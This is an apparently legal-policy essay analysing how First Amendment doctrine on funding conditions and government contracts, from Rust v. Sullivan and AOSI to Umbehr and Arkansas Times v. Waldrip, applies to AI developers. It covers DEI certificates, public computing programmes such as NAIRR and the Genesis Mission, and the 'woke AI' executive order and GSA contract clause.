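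The challengers lost on the merits. They had brought a facial challenge, which attacks a rule as written rather than one use of it. Diaz said they had to show that a substantial number of the certificate's applications would be unconstitutional. They argued that the certificate singled out programmes that promote DEI and ignored those that oppose it. But the text covers only programmes that violate antidiscrimination law, and nobody has a First Amendment right to operate such a programme. The challengers also suspected that the administration regarded all DEI as illegal. Diaz wrote that they might be right, "but the Certification Provision doesn't say that."

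The certificate covers any programme the recipient runs, including those that receive no federal money. This gave the judges "some pause", but they did not think it was enough to make the certificate invalid, since the duty to obey antidiscrimination law covers those programmes too.

Trial judges had divided on the question in 2025. In *National Urban League v. Trump*, a judge in Washington, DC, reasoned much as the Fourth Circuit later did, and the Fourth Circuit quoted him repeatedly. It also quoted a federal trial judge in northern California, who distinguished advocating a violation of the law from committing one. But in *Chicago Women in Trades v. Trump*, a judge in Illinois temporarily barred the Labor Department from requiring the certificate. He was troubled that the government would not say which DEI programmes it considered illegal. The Fourth Circuit's decision does not bind courts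 in Illinois.

In its February 2026 decision, the court sent the Maryland case back to Judge Abelson, leaving no order in that case blocking the certificate, but it did not approve the government's view of the law. The law firm Ogletree Deakins stressed that the court had not defined "unlawful DEI" and that employers could still challenge particular enforcement actions. In a separate opinion, Diaz wrote of "important programs terminated by keyword" and advised disappointed readers to follow the law and continue their work.

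### "I obey the law" and "I accept your view of the law"

The Fourth Circuit treated the certificate as a statement that the recipient obeys the law. As in *Cole*, someone who promises only to obey the law gives up no right. If the agency thinks a mentoring scheme is illegal and the recipient disagrees, a court decides whether it is illegal.

AmeriCorps, the federal agency for national service, told the city of Baltimore to certify something different: that its awards complied with all the administration's executive orders and did not "include any activities that promote DEI activities". Because this wording doesn't mention illegality, a city that was sure its mentoring scheme was lawful could sign the certificate in Executive Order 14173 but not this one. Rushing thought AmeriCorps was enforcing a separate executive order about what federal money pays for, and she was probably right, since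 the demand was limited to the funded awards. The same demand would be much harder to defend if it covered everything a recipient does.

Even a certificate that says only "I obey the law" can lead people to follow the agency's view of the law. Suppose a laboratory's lawyers think there is a 90% chance that a recruitment scheme is lawful. If the scheme is worth $50,000 a year to the laboratory and the contract is worth $2 million, dropping the scheme may look cheaper than a 10% chance of a lawsuit for $6 million. The agency has then stopped a scheme that was probably lawful without having to defend its view in court. Diaz answered that the laboratory can dispute that view if the government takes action against it, but this helps only laboratories willing to sign and wait.

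Honest belief gives laboratories some protection. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court held that knowledge under the False Claims Act depends on what the defendant actually believed. A laboratory that sincerely believed its scheme was lawful did not knowingly lie, even if a court later disagrees. But a memo in which its lawyers discuss the 10% risk could become evidence that it was reckless.

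The Fourth Circuit also did not decide whether the certificate is too vague, because the challengers had made that argument only about other parts of the executive orders. It rejected the vagueness argument against a provision on ending grants, relying on an arts funding case in which the Supreme Court had tolerated unclear criteria because the government was acting as "patron rather than as sovereign". That reasoning fits a certificate less well, because an artist who misjudges an unclear criterion loses a grant, while a contractor that signs an unclear certificate can owe triple damages.

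### Certifying that a model is "unbiased" or "safe"

Decades of court decisions give meaning to the phrase "applicable Federal anti-discrimination laws." No comparable body of law defines an "unbiased" or "safe" AI model, so a developer that certifies either one cannot defend its certification by saying that it obeys the law. Unless the contract defines the term, the developer is in much the same position as Cramp, because it may know everything about its model and still not know whether the word applies.

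Suppose a developer runs the earlier test on model M with 1,000 pairs of political questions. The model refuses 40 questions about one party and 52 about the other, or 4.0% against 5.2%. One official might ignore the gap while another might call it proof of bias. But if the certificate reads "refusal rates on this test differ by less than two percentage points", the developer can sign with confidence, and anyone who doubts the claim can repeat the test.

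"Safe" is harder still. Someone who tries long enough can usually get a large language model to produce something harmful, so no honest developer could sign if "safe" meant that it never did. The word must mean "safe enough", so the developer has to guess how much risk the agency will accept.

A vague certificate can also discourage testing. A developer that tests thoroughly will find faults, and its engineers' emails about them could later help prove that it knew the model was not "safe". A rival that tests less will have fewer such emails. The rule on deliberate ignorance is meant to deal with this, but it is easier to prove that a company ignored a test result than that it decided not to run the test.

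*Escobar* may protect developers in some cases. If an agency learns that a model fails a bias test but keeps using and paying for it, the developer can argue that the certificate of neutrality was never material. But the developer would be making this argument after a lawsuit had begun, and a small company might not be able to afford one.

For many purposes the agency can get a model that meets the standard without making anyone swear in a certificate that the model is unbiased. It can write the two-point limit into the contract, test the model itself, and require the developer to fix a failing model within 30 days or refund the money. A signed statement is more useful for facts that only the developer knows, such as whether it ran every test in the contract and reported all the results. A company that invents test results deserves a heavier penalty than one whose model narrowly fails, and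 the director can tell before she signs whether a statement about testing is true.

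## Conditions on a project and conditions on its recipient: public computing power

An agency that gives a laboratory time on a public supercomputer can decide what the laboratory uses the time for, but it has much less power over what the laboratory says about other things. Modern subsidy law relies on this difference between project conditions, which govern only how a recipient uses government money or resources, and recipient conditions, which govern what the recipient says or does outside the funded project.

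### Family planning clinics and their other work

The federal government pays for family planning services under Title X of the Public Health Service Act, which bars the use of its money in programmes "where abortion is a method of family planning". Under rules issued in 1988, staff on Title X projects could not counsel patients about abortion as a method of family planning, refer them for it or advocate it. Clinics also had to keep these projects physically and financially separate from any abortion work.

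Clinics and doctors challenged the rules, arguing that the government was favouring one side of a debate, and lost at the U.S. Supreme Court in *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991). The Court answered that a government that pays for one thing does not have to pay for its opposite. For example, when Congress set up a body to encourage democracy abroad, it did not also have to fund the promotion of communism and fascism.

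The clinics also relied on *Perry*, the case about the Texas college teacher. The Court replied that the rules applied to the Title X project, not the organisation that ran it. A clinic could still perform abortions and campaign for abortion rights if it did so separately and with other money. Its staff could also campaign when they were not working on the project.

The Court contrasted this with *FCC v. League of Women Voters* (1984), where it had struck down a ban on editorials by public broadcasters that received federal grants. Under the ban, a station that got 1% of its income from those grants could not use the other 99% to broadcast an editorial. The Court said the ban would have been valid if it had let stations editorialise through affiliates that used no federal money.

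A small clinic may be unable to afford a second set of premises to keep its activities separate, a problem the Court did not dwell on in *Rust*. Separation is much easier for computing power, because a supercomputer records which user ran which job and for how long. A laboratory can therefore keep its public processor-hours apart from its own without building anything.

In *Rust*, the U.S. Supreme Court also noted that universities are so important to free expression that the government has less power to control speech there through funding conditions, especially vague or sweeping ones. Many users of public computing power work at universities.

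### The policy against prostitution

In 2003 Congress authorised billions of dollars to fight HIV/AIDS abroad and attached two conditions. Recipients could not use the money to promote or advocate the legalisation or practice of prostitution. They also needed "a policy explicitly opposing prostitution and sex trafficking", and federal agencies made them agree in the award document that they opposed both. This second condition became known as the Policy Requirement.

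Several American groups wanted to stay neutral on prostitution. Their work included promoting safer sex in India and trying to prevent mothers in Kenya from passing HIV to their children. They feared that an official policy against prostitution would offend some host governments and make it harder to work with prostitutes. They also worried that they would have to censor their privately funded discussions of how to prevent HIV among prostitutes.

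Two of the groups sued in 2005, and the challengers won six to two at the U.S. Supreme Court in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International, Inc* (2013). Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a law directly ordering organisations to oppose prostitution would plainly violate the First Amendment. He accepted that someone who dislikes a funding condition must usually decline the money, but said the government may not use its funding to regulate speech outside the programme it is paying for.

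Because the government conceded that the first condition was enough to keep federal money from promoting prostitution, Roberts concluded that the Policy Requirement must do something more. A clinic can stop discussing abortion in one building and continue in another, but a group cannot profess a belief while it spends federal money and then claim to be neutral "on its own time and dime". Roberts wrote that the requirement went beyond defining the programme to "defining the recipient".

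The government replied that it was only choosing suitable partners. Roberts answered that the requirement continued after the agency had chosen a group, and that breaking it could end the grant. He added that the government had said it wanted recipients to adopt its position, which is different from looking for groups that already held it. Congress had also exempted the World Health Organization, UN agencies and two other bodies from the requirement, so it evidently thought some organisations could do the work without such a policy.

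Roberts admitted that the line between the two kinds of condition is "hardly clear", because the government can redefine its programme to include almost any condition. An agency could describe its programme as "computing power for laboratories that take extinction seriously" and say that the belief is part of the programme. The Court has said that relabelling a condition in this way does not always make it constitutional, but has given no rule for when it does.

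This test is easier for a developer to use than Vinson's balancing in *Douds*. Roberts asked what the condition covered, not how much it burdened the groups. The groups therefore did not have to show that they needed the money, and Roberts could avoid most of the dispute about baselines. Access to the labour board was not a grant of money, so the 2013 decision does not directly overrule what Vinson wrote about belief. But a union officer could not confine his beliefs to the union's dealings with the Board, just as an AIDS charity could not confine its beliefs to a federal project.

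### Why affiliates did not solve the problem

While the case was in the lower courts, the agencies issued guidelines that let a recipient work with an affiliate that did not oppose prostitution, if the two were sufficiently independent. Officials would consider whether the two were legally separate and had separate staff, accounts, premises and signs.

The government said this let a group adopt the policy, take the money and express other views through an affiliate. Alternatively, the group could stay neutral and set up an affiliate to adopt the policy and receive the money. In *Rust* and the broadcasting case, the Court had treated separate programmes or affiliates as a way for an organisation to keep its freedom of speech.

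Roberts thought that speaking through an affiliate did not work when the condition concerned the recipient's beliefs. If the affiliate is independent, the recipient is not expressing its own view when the affiliate speaks. If people identify the affiliate with the recipient, the recipient can express its view only "at the price of evident hypocrisy".

An AI company would face the same problem if it set up a subsidiary to sign a statement about extinction and receive the processor-hours. If the subsidiary had its own director and staff, the company's researchers would not get the hours. If the subsidiary shared the company's director and staff, the director would be affirming a belief on behalf of the subsidiary while denying it on behalf of the company.

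### Scalia's dissent

Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by Clarence Thomas, thought the Policy Requirement was an ordinary way of choosing people to carry out a policy. He wrote that governments have to prefer some ideas to others and can prefer helpers who believe in those ideas. A programme to encourage healthy eating need not hire the "American Gourmet Society", even if the society has nothing against healthy food. In his view, an organisation that disagreed could decline the money and would be as free as before.

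Scalia also objected to the distinction between speech inside and outside a programme. He argued that what clinics said elsewhere did not matter in *Rust* because that programme was not trying to reduce abortion, whereas the AIDS programme was trying to eliminate prostitution, so support for prostitution harmed it wherever the support came from. He added that a group that gets federal money for its AIDS work can spend more of its own money on opposing the government's policy. Roberts had answered that the government offered no evidence that federal money replaced private money in this way. Scalia called this answer naive and thought an obvious risk was enough to justify the condition.

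Scalia did accept that the belief should be relevant to the programme. He said that his principle would not allow the government to exclude companies from defence contracts for refusing to renounce prostitution. But he also doubted that a condition on a minor programme would count as coercion even if it was irrelevant, so it is unclear how much protection his limit offers.

### Foreign affiliates and foreign developers

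The 2013 ruling protected American organisations, but the government kept applying the Policy Requirement to their foreign affiliates. In 2020 the Supreme Court allowed this by five votes to three, in an opinion by Justice Brett Kavanaugh, according to SCOTUSblog's *United States Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International*. The Court reasoned that foreign citizens outside the United States and its territories have no rights under the US Constitution, and that separately incorporated organisations have separate legal rights, according to JURIST's *Supreme Court limits First Amendment rights of US companies’ foreign affiliates* (2020).

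Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, warned that the decision could "seriously impede" Americans who speak to the world through foreign affiliates. He seemed to have news networks such as CNN in mind, according to Howe (2020), in *Opinion analysis*. His concern fits with what Roberts had said about hypocrisy. If an American charity's Kenyan affiliate has the same name and condemns prostitution, Kenyans may reasonably think that the charity condemns it too.

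An AI developer's First Amendment protection depends largely on where it is incorporated and where it works. A French company working in Paris could not use the First Amendment to resist a belief attestation, and neither could an American developer's London subsidiary if it was separately incorporated there. The rule about separate incorporation should help the French company's American subsidiary, which is an American organisation with its own rights. The 2020 decision does not remove protection from a French researcher at a laboratory in California, because she is in the United States.

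### How the government allots computing power

The National Science Foundation (NSF) leads the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), the main federal programme that gives AI researchers computing power. NAIRR's pilot began in 2024 and has supported over 800 research projects, according to the NSF. The NSF is now setting up a permanent operations centre for NAIRR.

According to *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026), an applicant writes a proposal of up to three pages. At least two reviewers consider whether the project fits the programme's focus areas, whether the method is feasible, whether the team has relevant experience, and how much computing power the project needs. A committee then matches successful projects to machines. The project must involve AI, and everyone on it must work through an eligible organisation based in the United States, though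 most of the machines are open to people who are not US citizens. The 2020 ruling on foreign affiliates should therefore rarely matter here.

The programme is not designed for the largest AI companies. *NAIRR Program*, published by the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility, a federal supercomputing centre, lists universities, non-profits, government bodies, and start-ups and small businesses with federal grants as eligible. Anthropic and OpenAI are among NAIRR's suppliers and offer researchers access to their models. The First Amendment would not apply if one of these companies decided on its own to ask researchers to sign a statement of belief, but it probably would if the NSF had told the company to ask.

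The Energy Department owns much larger machines and works more closely with industry. In the White House order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), President Trump created a programme to speed up science with AI and told the department to build a platform that includes its supercomputers and cloud computing. He also told it to draw up standard agreements for outside partners. The department soon had agreements with 24 organisations, including Elon Musk's company xAI, according to its *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*. By October 2026 the mission had 297 projects, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). One project, led by Commonwealth Fusion Systems, is a computer model of an experimental fusion device.

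Here too, the large technology companies mostly give computing power rather than receive it. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* that 11 partners had promised $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits. Nvidia promised $1 billion and OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google also contributed. A threat to withhold processor time would therefore put much more pressure on a university group or a start-up than on these companies.

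The government also offers land. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, for private data centres. A developer that leases such a site must still pay for its own processors. Rules on security or electricity at the site would be project conditions, but a rule about what the company says in public would not.

### What users agree to

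Many of NAIRR's machines also belong to ACCESS, another NSF programme that allots time on supercomputers. Users must accept its terms when they create an account and again every 12 months, which happens to be how often union officers had to renew their affidavits. Under ACCESS's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), users promise, among other things, to:

- use the machines only for work consistent with their approved project, and not for financial gain;
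- protect their passwords and report security breaches;
- obey the law, including export controls;
- credit ACCESS in their publications.

A project's leader also attests that each account belongs to the right person, and must ensure that no user is under a federal research security prohibition. That rule excludes some people because of their legal status, but it does not require them to state their opinions. Users who break the terms may lose access.

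NAIRR also requires projects to make their results openly available and report on their progress. State-backed programmes can have similar terms. Harrison's *Terms and conditions of use of Empire AI resources* allows researchers to use Empire AI, a computing consortium in New York, "only for the approved project activities".

None of these terms asks users what they believe about AI or anything else. They are commitment attestations, with a few statements of fact.

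NAIRR favours some subjects. In its first call for proposals, the NAIRR Pilot emphasised "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI" and invited work on making models obey safety guarantees. By January 2026 its list of focus areas began with AI for scientific discovery and also included interpretability, security and trust. An applicant who thinks fears about AI are exaggerated could have proposed a good project under either set of priorities. *Rust* allows the government to choose subjects in this way.

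Recipients of Genesis Mission awards sign a longer set of documents. The Department of Energy's *Other Transaction Agreement for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026) lists a main agreement and appendices on milestones or technical objectives, patents and data. One term, which restricts where companies manufacture but not what they say, applies long after a project ends. Companies must make products that use an invention from the project substantially in the United States unless they get a waiver, according to Inside Government Contracts' *DOE Announces a New Funding Opportunity Under the Genesis Mission* (2026).

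The Genesis order is less specific about who may use the platform. It calls for "the highest standards of vetting" of users and mentions security, privacy and export controls, but does not specify what else officials may consider. Officials could check whether an applicant has stolen data without raising a First Amendment problem, but checking whether she has criticised the government's AI policy would raise a serious one, even if she never had to sign anything.

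### Four statements for a million processor-hours

Suppose the laboratory from the earlier example receives a large award of a million processor-hours. Vista, a NAIRR machine in Texas with 608 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper processors, would need almost 69 days to supply it if it did nothing else. The laboratory also has 200,000 hours a year on its own machines, so if it uses the award within a year, the public will supply five-sixths of its computing power that year.

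The agency asks the director to sign four statements.

| Statement | What it covers | Likely result under the First Amendment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "We will use these hours only for the approved project." | The project | Valid |
| "We will publish the project's results." | The project | Valid |
| "We will run test Y on every model we release." | Everything the laboratory releases | Probably valid |
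| "We believe advanced AI could cause human extinction." | The laboratory's opinions everywhere | Invalid |

The statement about using the hours is the easiest to defend, and ACCESS users already make a similar promise. The statement leaves the laboratory free to use its own 200,000 hours as it likes.

The statement about publication can require the laboratory to speak without breaking the rule against compelled speech, because publication is part of the open research the agency is paying for and the laboratory chooses what conclusions to report. The agency could not also demand that the laboratory publish all its privately funded research. Its legal position would also be weaker, especially at a university, if it let researchers publish only findings that supported its policy.

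The statement about test Y is a recipient condition, because it covers models that never used a public processor. That alone does not make it invalid. In *Rumsfeld v. Forum for Academic and Institutional Rights* (2006), the Supreme Court upheld a law under which a whole university could lose federal money if one part of it refused to give military recruiters the same access as other employers. The Court reasoned that Congress could have required this access directly, and that the law regulated what universities did, not what they said. Congress could probably also require test Y directly, but a court that regarded releasing a model as speech would examine the condition more closely.

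The agency would still need authority from Congress to impose test Y. A law that directs an agency to share computers with researchers may not allow it to regulate everything those researchers release. Test Y would also impose a new duty, whereas the diversity certificate only requires recipients to obey laws that already apply.

The statement about extinction fails for the same reason as the Policy Requirement. The director cannot believe in the danger only during the hours that the public pays for. Even if the agency supplied just 1% of the laboratory's computing power, the statement would still cover everything she said about AI risk.

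An agency could still pay the laboratory to write a public leaflet warning about extinction, and reject a draft that called the risk imaginary. The leaflet is the project, and the director can write it without adopting its message as her own.

### Could a safety programme insist on believers?

Scalia's argument may be stronger for AI safety than it was for AIDS. Suppose Congress creates a computing programme solely to keep advanced AI under human control, and one applicant thinks the danger is imaginary. It could run every experiment it promised and still do poor work, because research involves many choices that outsiders can't easily check, such as which odd result to investigate. It could also use the million public hours for safety research and switch its own 200,000 hours from safety research to making its models more capable. The agency would then have helped to create the danger it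 was trying to prevent. On this view, asking applicants whether they believe in the danger is as reasonable as asking whether they can program.

A laboratory that receives public computing hours could move its own hours away from safety research, and a statement of belief does little to prevent this. A laboratory that sincerely fears extinction might still build more capable models, perhaps because it thinks a less careful rival will otherwise build them first. The agency could instead require the laboratory to keep using as many of its own hours for safety research as it did before the award. That condition would reach outside the project, but it would regulate conduct, and officials could check the laboratory's records.

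An applicant's beliefs are also a doubtful guide to the quality of their research. Someone who thinks a safety method is unnecessary may try harder to show that it doesn't work, and researchers find flaws through such attempts. Requiring a signed statement would mainly exclude honest sceptics, since others could sign it anyway. Reviewers can learn more from an applicant's earlier papers and detailed plans.

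Scalia's own example, that a view about prostitution is irrelevant to building warships, also limits the argument. NAIRR supports projects such as training models on medical images to detect disease, and a view about extinction is just as irrelevant to that work. His reasoning could support requiring a belief attestation from participants in a dedicated safety programme, but hardly from every user of public computing power.

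He had a better point about how agencies choose between applicants. He thought that if the government may not demand a relevant belief, it also may not prefer applicants who hold one, although agencies often do. Roberts said that the case was not about the government's ability to enlist people "with whom it already agrees", which leaves room for an agency to look for them. Reviewers might therefore favour laboratories that take extinction seriously in their published work, without asking anyone to sign anything. A rejected sceptic might never learn the reason. If she sued, then like Sindermann she would have to prove that the agency had rejected her because of her opinions and not her proposal.

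## Government contracts: specifying the product or the seller's views

An agency that buys a chatbot has to decide how it should answer. A tax office may want one that explains the tax code but declines to discuss whether taxes are too high. The office is only choosing what to buy, and the chatbot will often speak to the public on its behalf. The seller can still offer everyone else a chatbot that argues about taxes. If Congress imposed the same restriction on every chatbot in the country, it would be controlling what private companies publish and what their customers read.

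In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940), a dispute over minimum wages at firms that supplied the government, the Supreme Court said that the government has the same "unrestricted power" as a private business to choose its suppliers and set its terms. Holmes took a similar view of the policeman's job. The government still has roughly that freedom over the goods it buys, but its power to choose sellers by their politics has been limited since 1996.

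### Two contractors who annoyed local officials

Keen Umbehr hauled rubbish for Wabaunsee County, Kansas, and wrote newspaper columns and letters criticising the county commissioners, who voted to end his contract. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held by seven votes to two that the First Amendment protects contractors from losing a contract in retaliation for what they say.

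Justice Sandra Day O'Connor borrowed the test from *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), which protected an Illinois teacher whose school board had fired him for writing to a newspaper about its spending. Under that test, a court asks whether the employee was speaking as a citizen about a matter of public concern. If so, the court weighs the employee's interest in speaking against the government's interest in running its services efficiently. The employee must also show that the speech was a reason for the dismissal, and the government can still win by proving that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

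When the case involves a contractor, the court weighs the government's interests as a buyer rather than as an employer. O'Connor placed contractors between public employees, whom the government supervises every day, and people like the veterans in *Speiser*, who only wanted a tax exemption.

Suppose a developer supplies a chatbot to a benefits agency, and the developer's chief executive tells a newspaper that the government's AI policy is reckless. If the agency cancels the contract because of the interview, it will struggle to show that her remarks made the chatbot worse. If she had published claimants' private records to make her point, the agency would easily win a legal challenge to the cancellation.

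The Court decided *O'Hare Truck Service v. City of Northlake* on the same day. Northlake, Illinois, kept a list of companies it called to tow vehicles. When the owner of one company refused to give money to the mayor's re-election campaign and displayed the opponent's posters, the city removed his company from the list. The Court let him sue. It held that when a contractor loses work simply because of political allegiance, the government must show that the allegiance is an appropriate requirement for the work, and towing cars does not require supporting the mayor.

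A contract that required a seller's executives to swear that they shared the administration's views on AI would resemble Northlake's demand. It is hard to think of software that a company could supply only if its executives held those views.

Justice Antonin Scalia dissented in both cases, arguing that rewarding political friends with contracts was a tradition as old as the country and that legislatures had already limited it through competitive bidding laws. Those laws help, but they don't cover every contract, and an official can often find a respectable reason to reject a bid.

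Both contractors in these rulings already worked with the government, and O'Connor expressly did not decide whether a new bidder could sue. Federal appeals courts have since disagreed. The Third Circuit refused to extend the protection to people without an existing commercial relationship in *McClintock v. Eichelberger* (1999), while the Fifth Circuit let a rejected bidder sue in *Oscar Renda Contracting v. City of Lubbock* (2006). An AI start-up seeking its first contract may therefore have less protection than a company that already sells to the government.

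### The Arkansas boycott certificate

Umbehr and the towing company had to prove why officials dropped them. The *Arkansas Times*, a newspaper, lost advertising from a public college because it would not sign a form required by a 2017 Arkansas law. Under the law, companies with public contracts must certify that they are not boycotting Israel and will not do so during the contract. The newspaper had sold advertisements to the college for years and had never boycotted Israel, but its publisher refused to sign a political pledge in return for advertising.

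The law still lets a company that will not sign win the contract if it charges at least 20% less than the cheapest company that signs. If the cheapest signer bids $10,000, a company that refuses must bid $8,000 or less, so refusing costs it at least $2,000.

In *Arkansas Times v. Waldrip* (2022), the full Eighth Circuit upheld the certificate. The law defined a boycott as refusing to deal, ending business, or taking "other actions" meant to limit commercial relations with Israel. The judges read "other actions" narrowly, to cover only commercial decisions like the two listed before it, so the newspaper could publish editorials against Israel and even call for a boycott, as long as it did not itself boycott Israel. The judges thought a decision not to buy something expresses nothing by itself, because an observer would not know the reason unless the buyer explained it. They treated the signature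 as incidental to a rule about conduct.

Judge Jane Kelly, dissenting, thought "other actions" naturally included speech, such as urging others to join a boycott. A company deciding whether to sign had only the law's wording to go on, and she thought that wording could discourage it from speaking. Before the *Waldrip* ruling, a federal judge in Kansas had blocked a similar certificate after a teacher who was boycotting Israeli goods sued. The Supreme Court declined to review *Waldrip* in 2023, so the disagreement about boycotts remains.

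*Waldrip* helps a government that asks AI developers to promise conduct, such as running a specified test. It helps much less with a term about what a model says. An observer learns nothing about a newspaper's opinions from its choice of printer, but a model's answer to a question about affirmative action consists of words on a political subject.

### The order against "woke AI"

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025. He directed agency heads to buy only large language models "developed in accordance with" two "Unbiased AI Principles".

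The truth-seeking principle requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, to give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. These are product features. Trump gave the example of a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in its images, and any buyer could reasonably reject a product for that.

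One of the two sentences in the principle of ideological neutrality requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". This is also a product feature, but the only dogma it names belongs to one side of American politics. The order's description of DEI includes suppressing facts about race or sex, which is a fault in almost any product. It also includes the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. A model that accurately explains what sociologists mean by systemic racism has arguably incorporated the concept.

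Under the other sentence, developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs, unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them. In a contract, this becomes a promise about how the developer builds the model. A developer who strongly supports DEI programmes could make and keep that promise, so the promise is not a belief attestation.

Trump also told the budget office to let vendors comply by being open about any ideological judgements in a model. They can do so by disclosing its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a user types anything), its specifications or its test results. A vendor that breaks the terms and does not fix the problem within a reasonable time may have to pay for the model's removal.

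### What vendors must hand over

The White House budget director, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies in December how to apply the order. He repeated the neutrality principle but left out the words "such as DEI". His instructions mostly concern disclosure. Agencies must request at least these from every vendor of a language model:

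- the developer's acceptable use policy;
- a model, system or data card, which summarises such things as training, known risks and test scores;
- guides for users;
- a way for users to report outputs that break the principles.

Most large developers already publish the first three. An agency may ask for more if its planned use calls for it, particularly if the public will use the model. It can request the system prompt, the kinds of output that filters block, and the results of bias tests, including tests with paired prompts on political topics. It can also ask which changes the developer made to comply with other governments' rules, so a developer that adjusted its model for European or state law would have to disclose that.

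Vought told agencies to avoid demanding model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) where feasible. The requirements do not apply to national security systems, although he encouraged agencies to follow them there. They expire in December 2027 unless the budget office extends them. He also told agencies to label the relevant requirements as material to payment, which could increase a vendor's risk of liability under the False Claims Act.

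The law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* describes the guidance as relatively limited, because it does not prohibit agencies from buying any particular model. A writer for Lawfare complained that the guidance is too weak, since vendors can evaluate themselves. Both descriptions are fair. Agencies get a good deal of information under the guidance, but it does not settle how officials should use it. For example, it does not explain whether a system prompt telling a model to use people's preferred pronouns reflects an ideological judgement or politeness.

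Agencies have to turn the guidance into contract terms. In May 2026 the Department of Energy told its contracting staff in a letter that agencies "must enforce" the two principles when they buy language models.

### Three versions of one contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts through which many other agencies buy, so its contract wording matters more than most agencies' wording does. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), published in March, was stricter than the order. It named "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as a dogma. It also prohibited contractors from intentionally encoding ideological judgements, without the order's exception for judgements that users can see. A developer that published its model's values could therefore have satisfied the order and still broken the contract.

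The March draft would also have let the government test a model with its own benchmarks and keep them secret. It would have given the government a licence to use the model for "any lawful Government purpose", much like the "all lawful uses" wording that Anthropic and the Defense Department were disputing.

GSA's second draft, published in June, dropped the reference to DEI but kept the principles, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, noted that the contractor's duty had become stricter, from making "commercial efforts" to follow the principles in the March draft to having to "ensure" that the model followed them in the June draft. The privacy group EPIC (2026) and three other organisations asked GSA to remove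 the principles as "ill-defined", though they welcomed other changes, including the removal of the term on lawful purposes. Companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to parts of the draft, as Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

The latest version took effect on 19 October 2026, and GSA plans to follow it with formal rulemaking. It drops the ban on encoding "partisan or ideological judgments", according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The contractor must instead use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" the model to prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity when answering factual questions, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty. The contractor must also tell the government within seven days about any change that materially increases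 bias or reduces truthfulness.

The government kept its right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. It can now stop using a model at any time. If it terminates for cause, the contractor may owe the costs of removing the model, but GSA capped these at 25% of the affected order's value.

Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, reports that Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the removal of most references to the principles with "Hallelujah". She added that GSA was limited in what it could do while the order was in force. Under the order, agencies must still require compliance with both principles in every contract for a language model. The clause still lets the government request documents and testing methods related to "unbiased AI principles", but GSA deleted its list of the principles, so a contractor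 has to consult the order to learn what the phrase means.

None of these texts asks anyone to state an opinion.

| Source and term | What the developer has to do | Kind of term |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Order: truth-seeking | Supply a model that answers factual questions truthfully | Product feature |
| Order: neutral tools | Supply a model that does not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" | Product feature with a political standard |
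| Order: "intentionally encode" | Not build in partisan judgements that users cannot see | Promise |
| Budget office memorandum | Hand over policies and model cards, and sometimes system prompts and bias tests | Disclosure |
| GSA clause: factual answers | Use "reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate and objective | Promise |
| GSA clause: government tests | Accept tests for "unsolicited ideological content" | Product feature that the clause leaves vague |
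| GSA clause: changes to the model | Report a material increase in bias within seven days | Disclosure |

Contractors must also collect attestations from subcontractors to help show that they comply with the clause, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. These attestations concern compliance with contract terms, not anyone's politics.

"Unsolicited ideological content" is the most worrying phrase left in the clause. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, told Will that she didn't know exactly what it meant and feared officials could use it to label content ideological and refuse to work with whoever produced it. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought that even "objectivity" left officials some room to pressure a vendor, but less than the earlier drafts had. He is right that the risk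 has fallen, because a contractor that has promised "reasonable efforts" can defend itself by showing what it did, even if an official dislikes some of the model's answers.

### Does the pressure reach the commercial model?

Critics of the order worry more about what AI models will show the public than about what they will show federal employees. Crowell & Moring noted that the United States government is the world's largest buyer of goods and services, and its terms can affect how companies design their products. Developers also tend to sell the same underlying model to many customers. At the signing, Trump encouraged all American companies "to join us in rejecting poisonous Marxism in our technology", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

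Defenders of the order can point to limits in its text. Trump wrote that the government should be slow to regulate how AI models work "in the private marketplace". The order bans only ideological judgements that a developer encodes intentionally, so a model that picked up a slant from its training data does not violate the ban. A developer that did encode such judgements can comply by disclosing them. It can also sell the government a separate version, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do for some federal customers.

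The contract terms partly support the idea of a separate version. The March draft provided for tests of the system "as deployed and configured for government users", and Vought suggested asking about instructions that a customer can add to a model. But the order covers how a model was "developed", and the current GSA clause uses the words "design" and "train". Developers usually take those steps before making a version for a particular customer.

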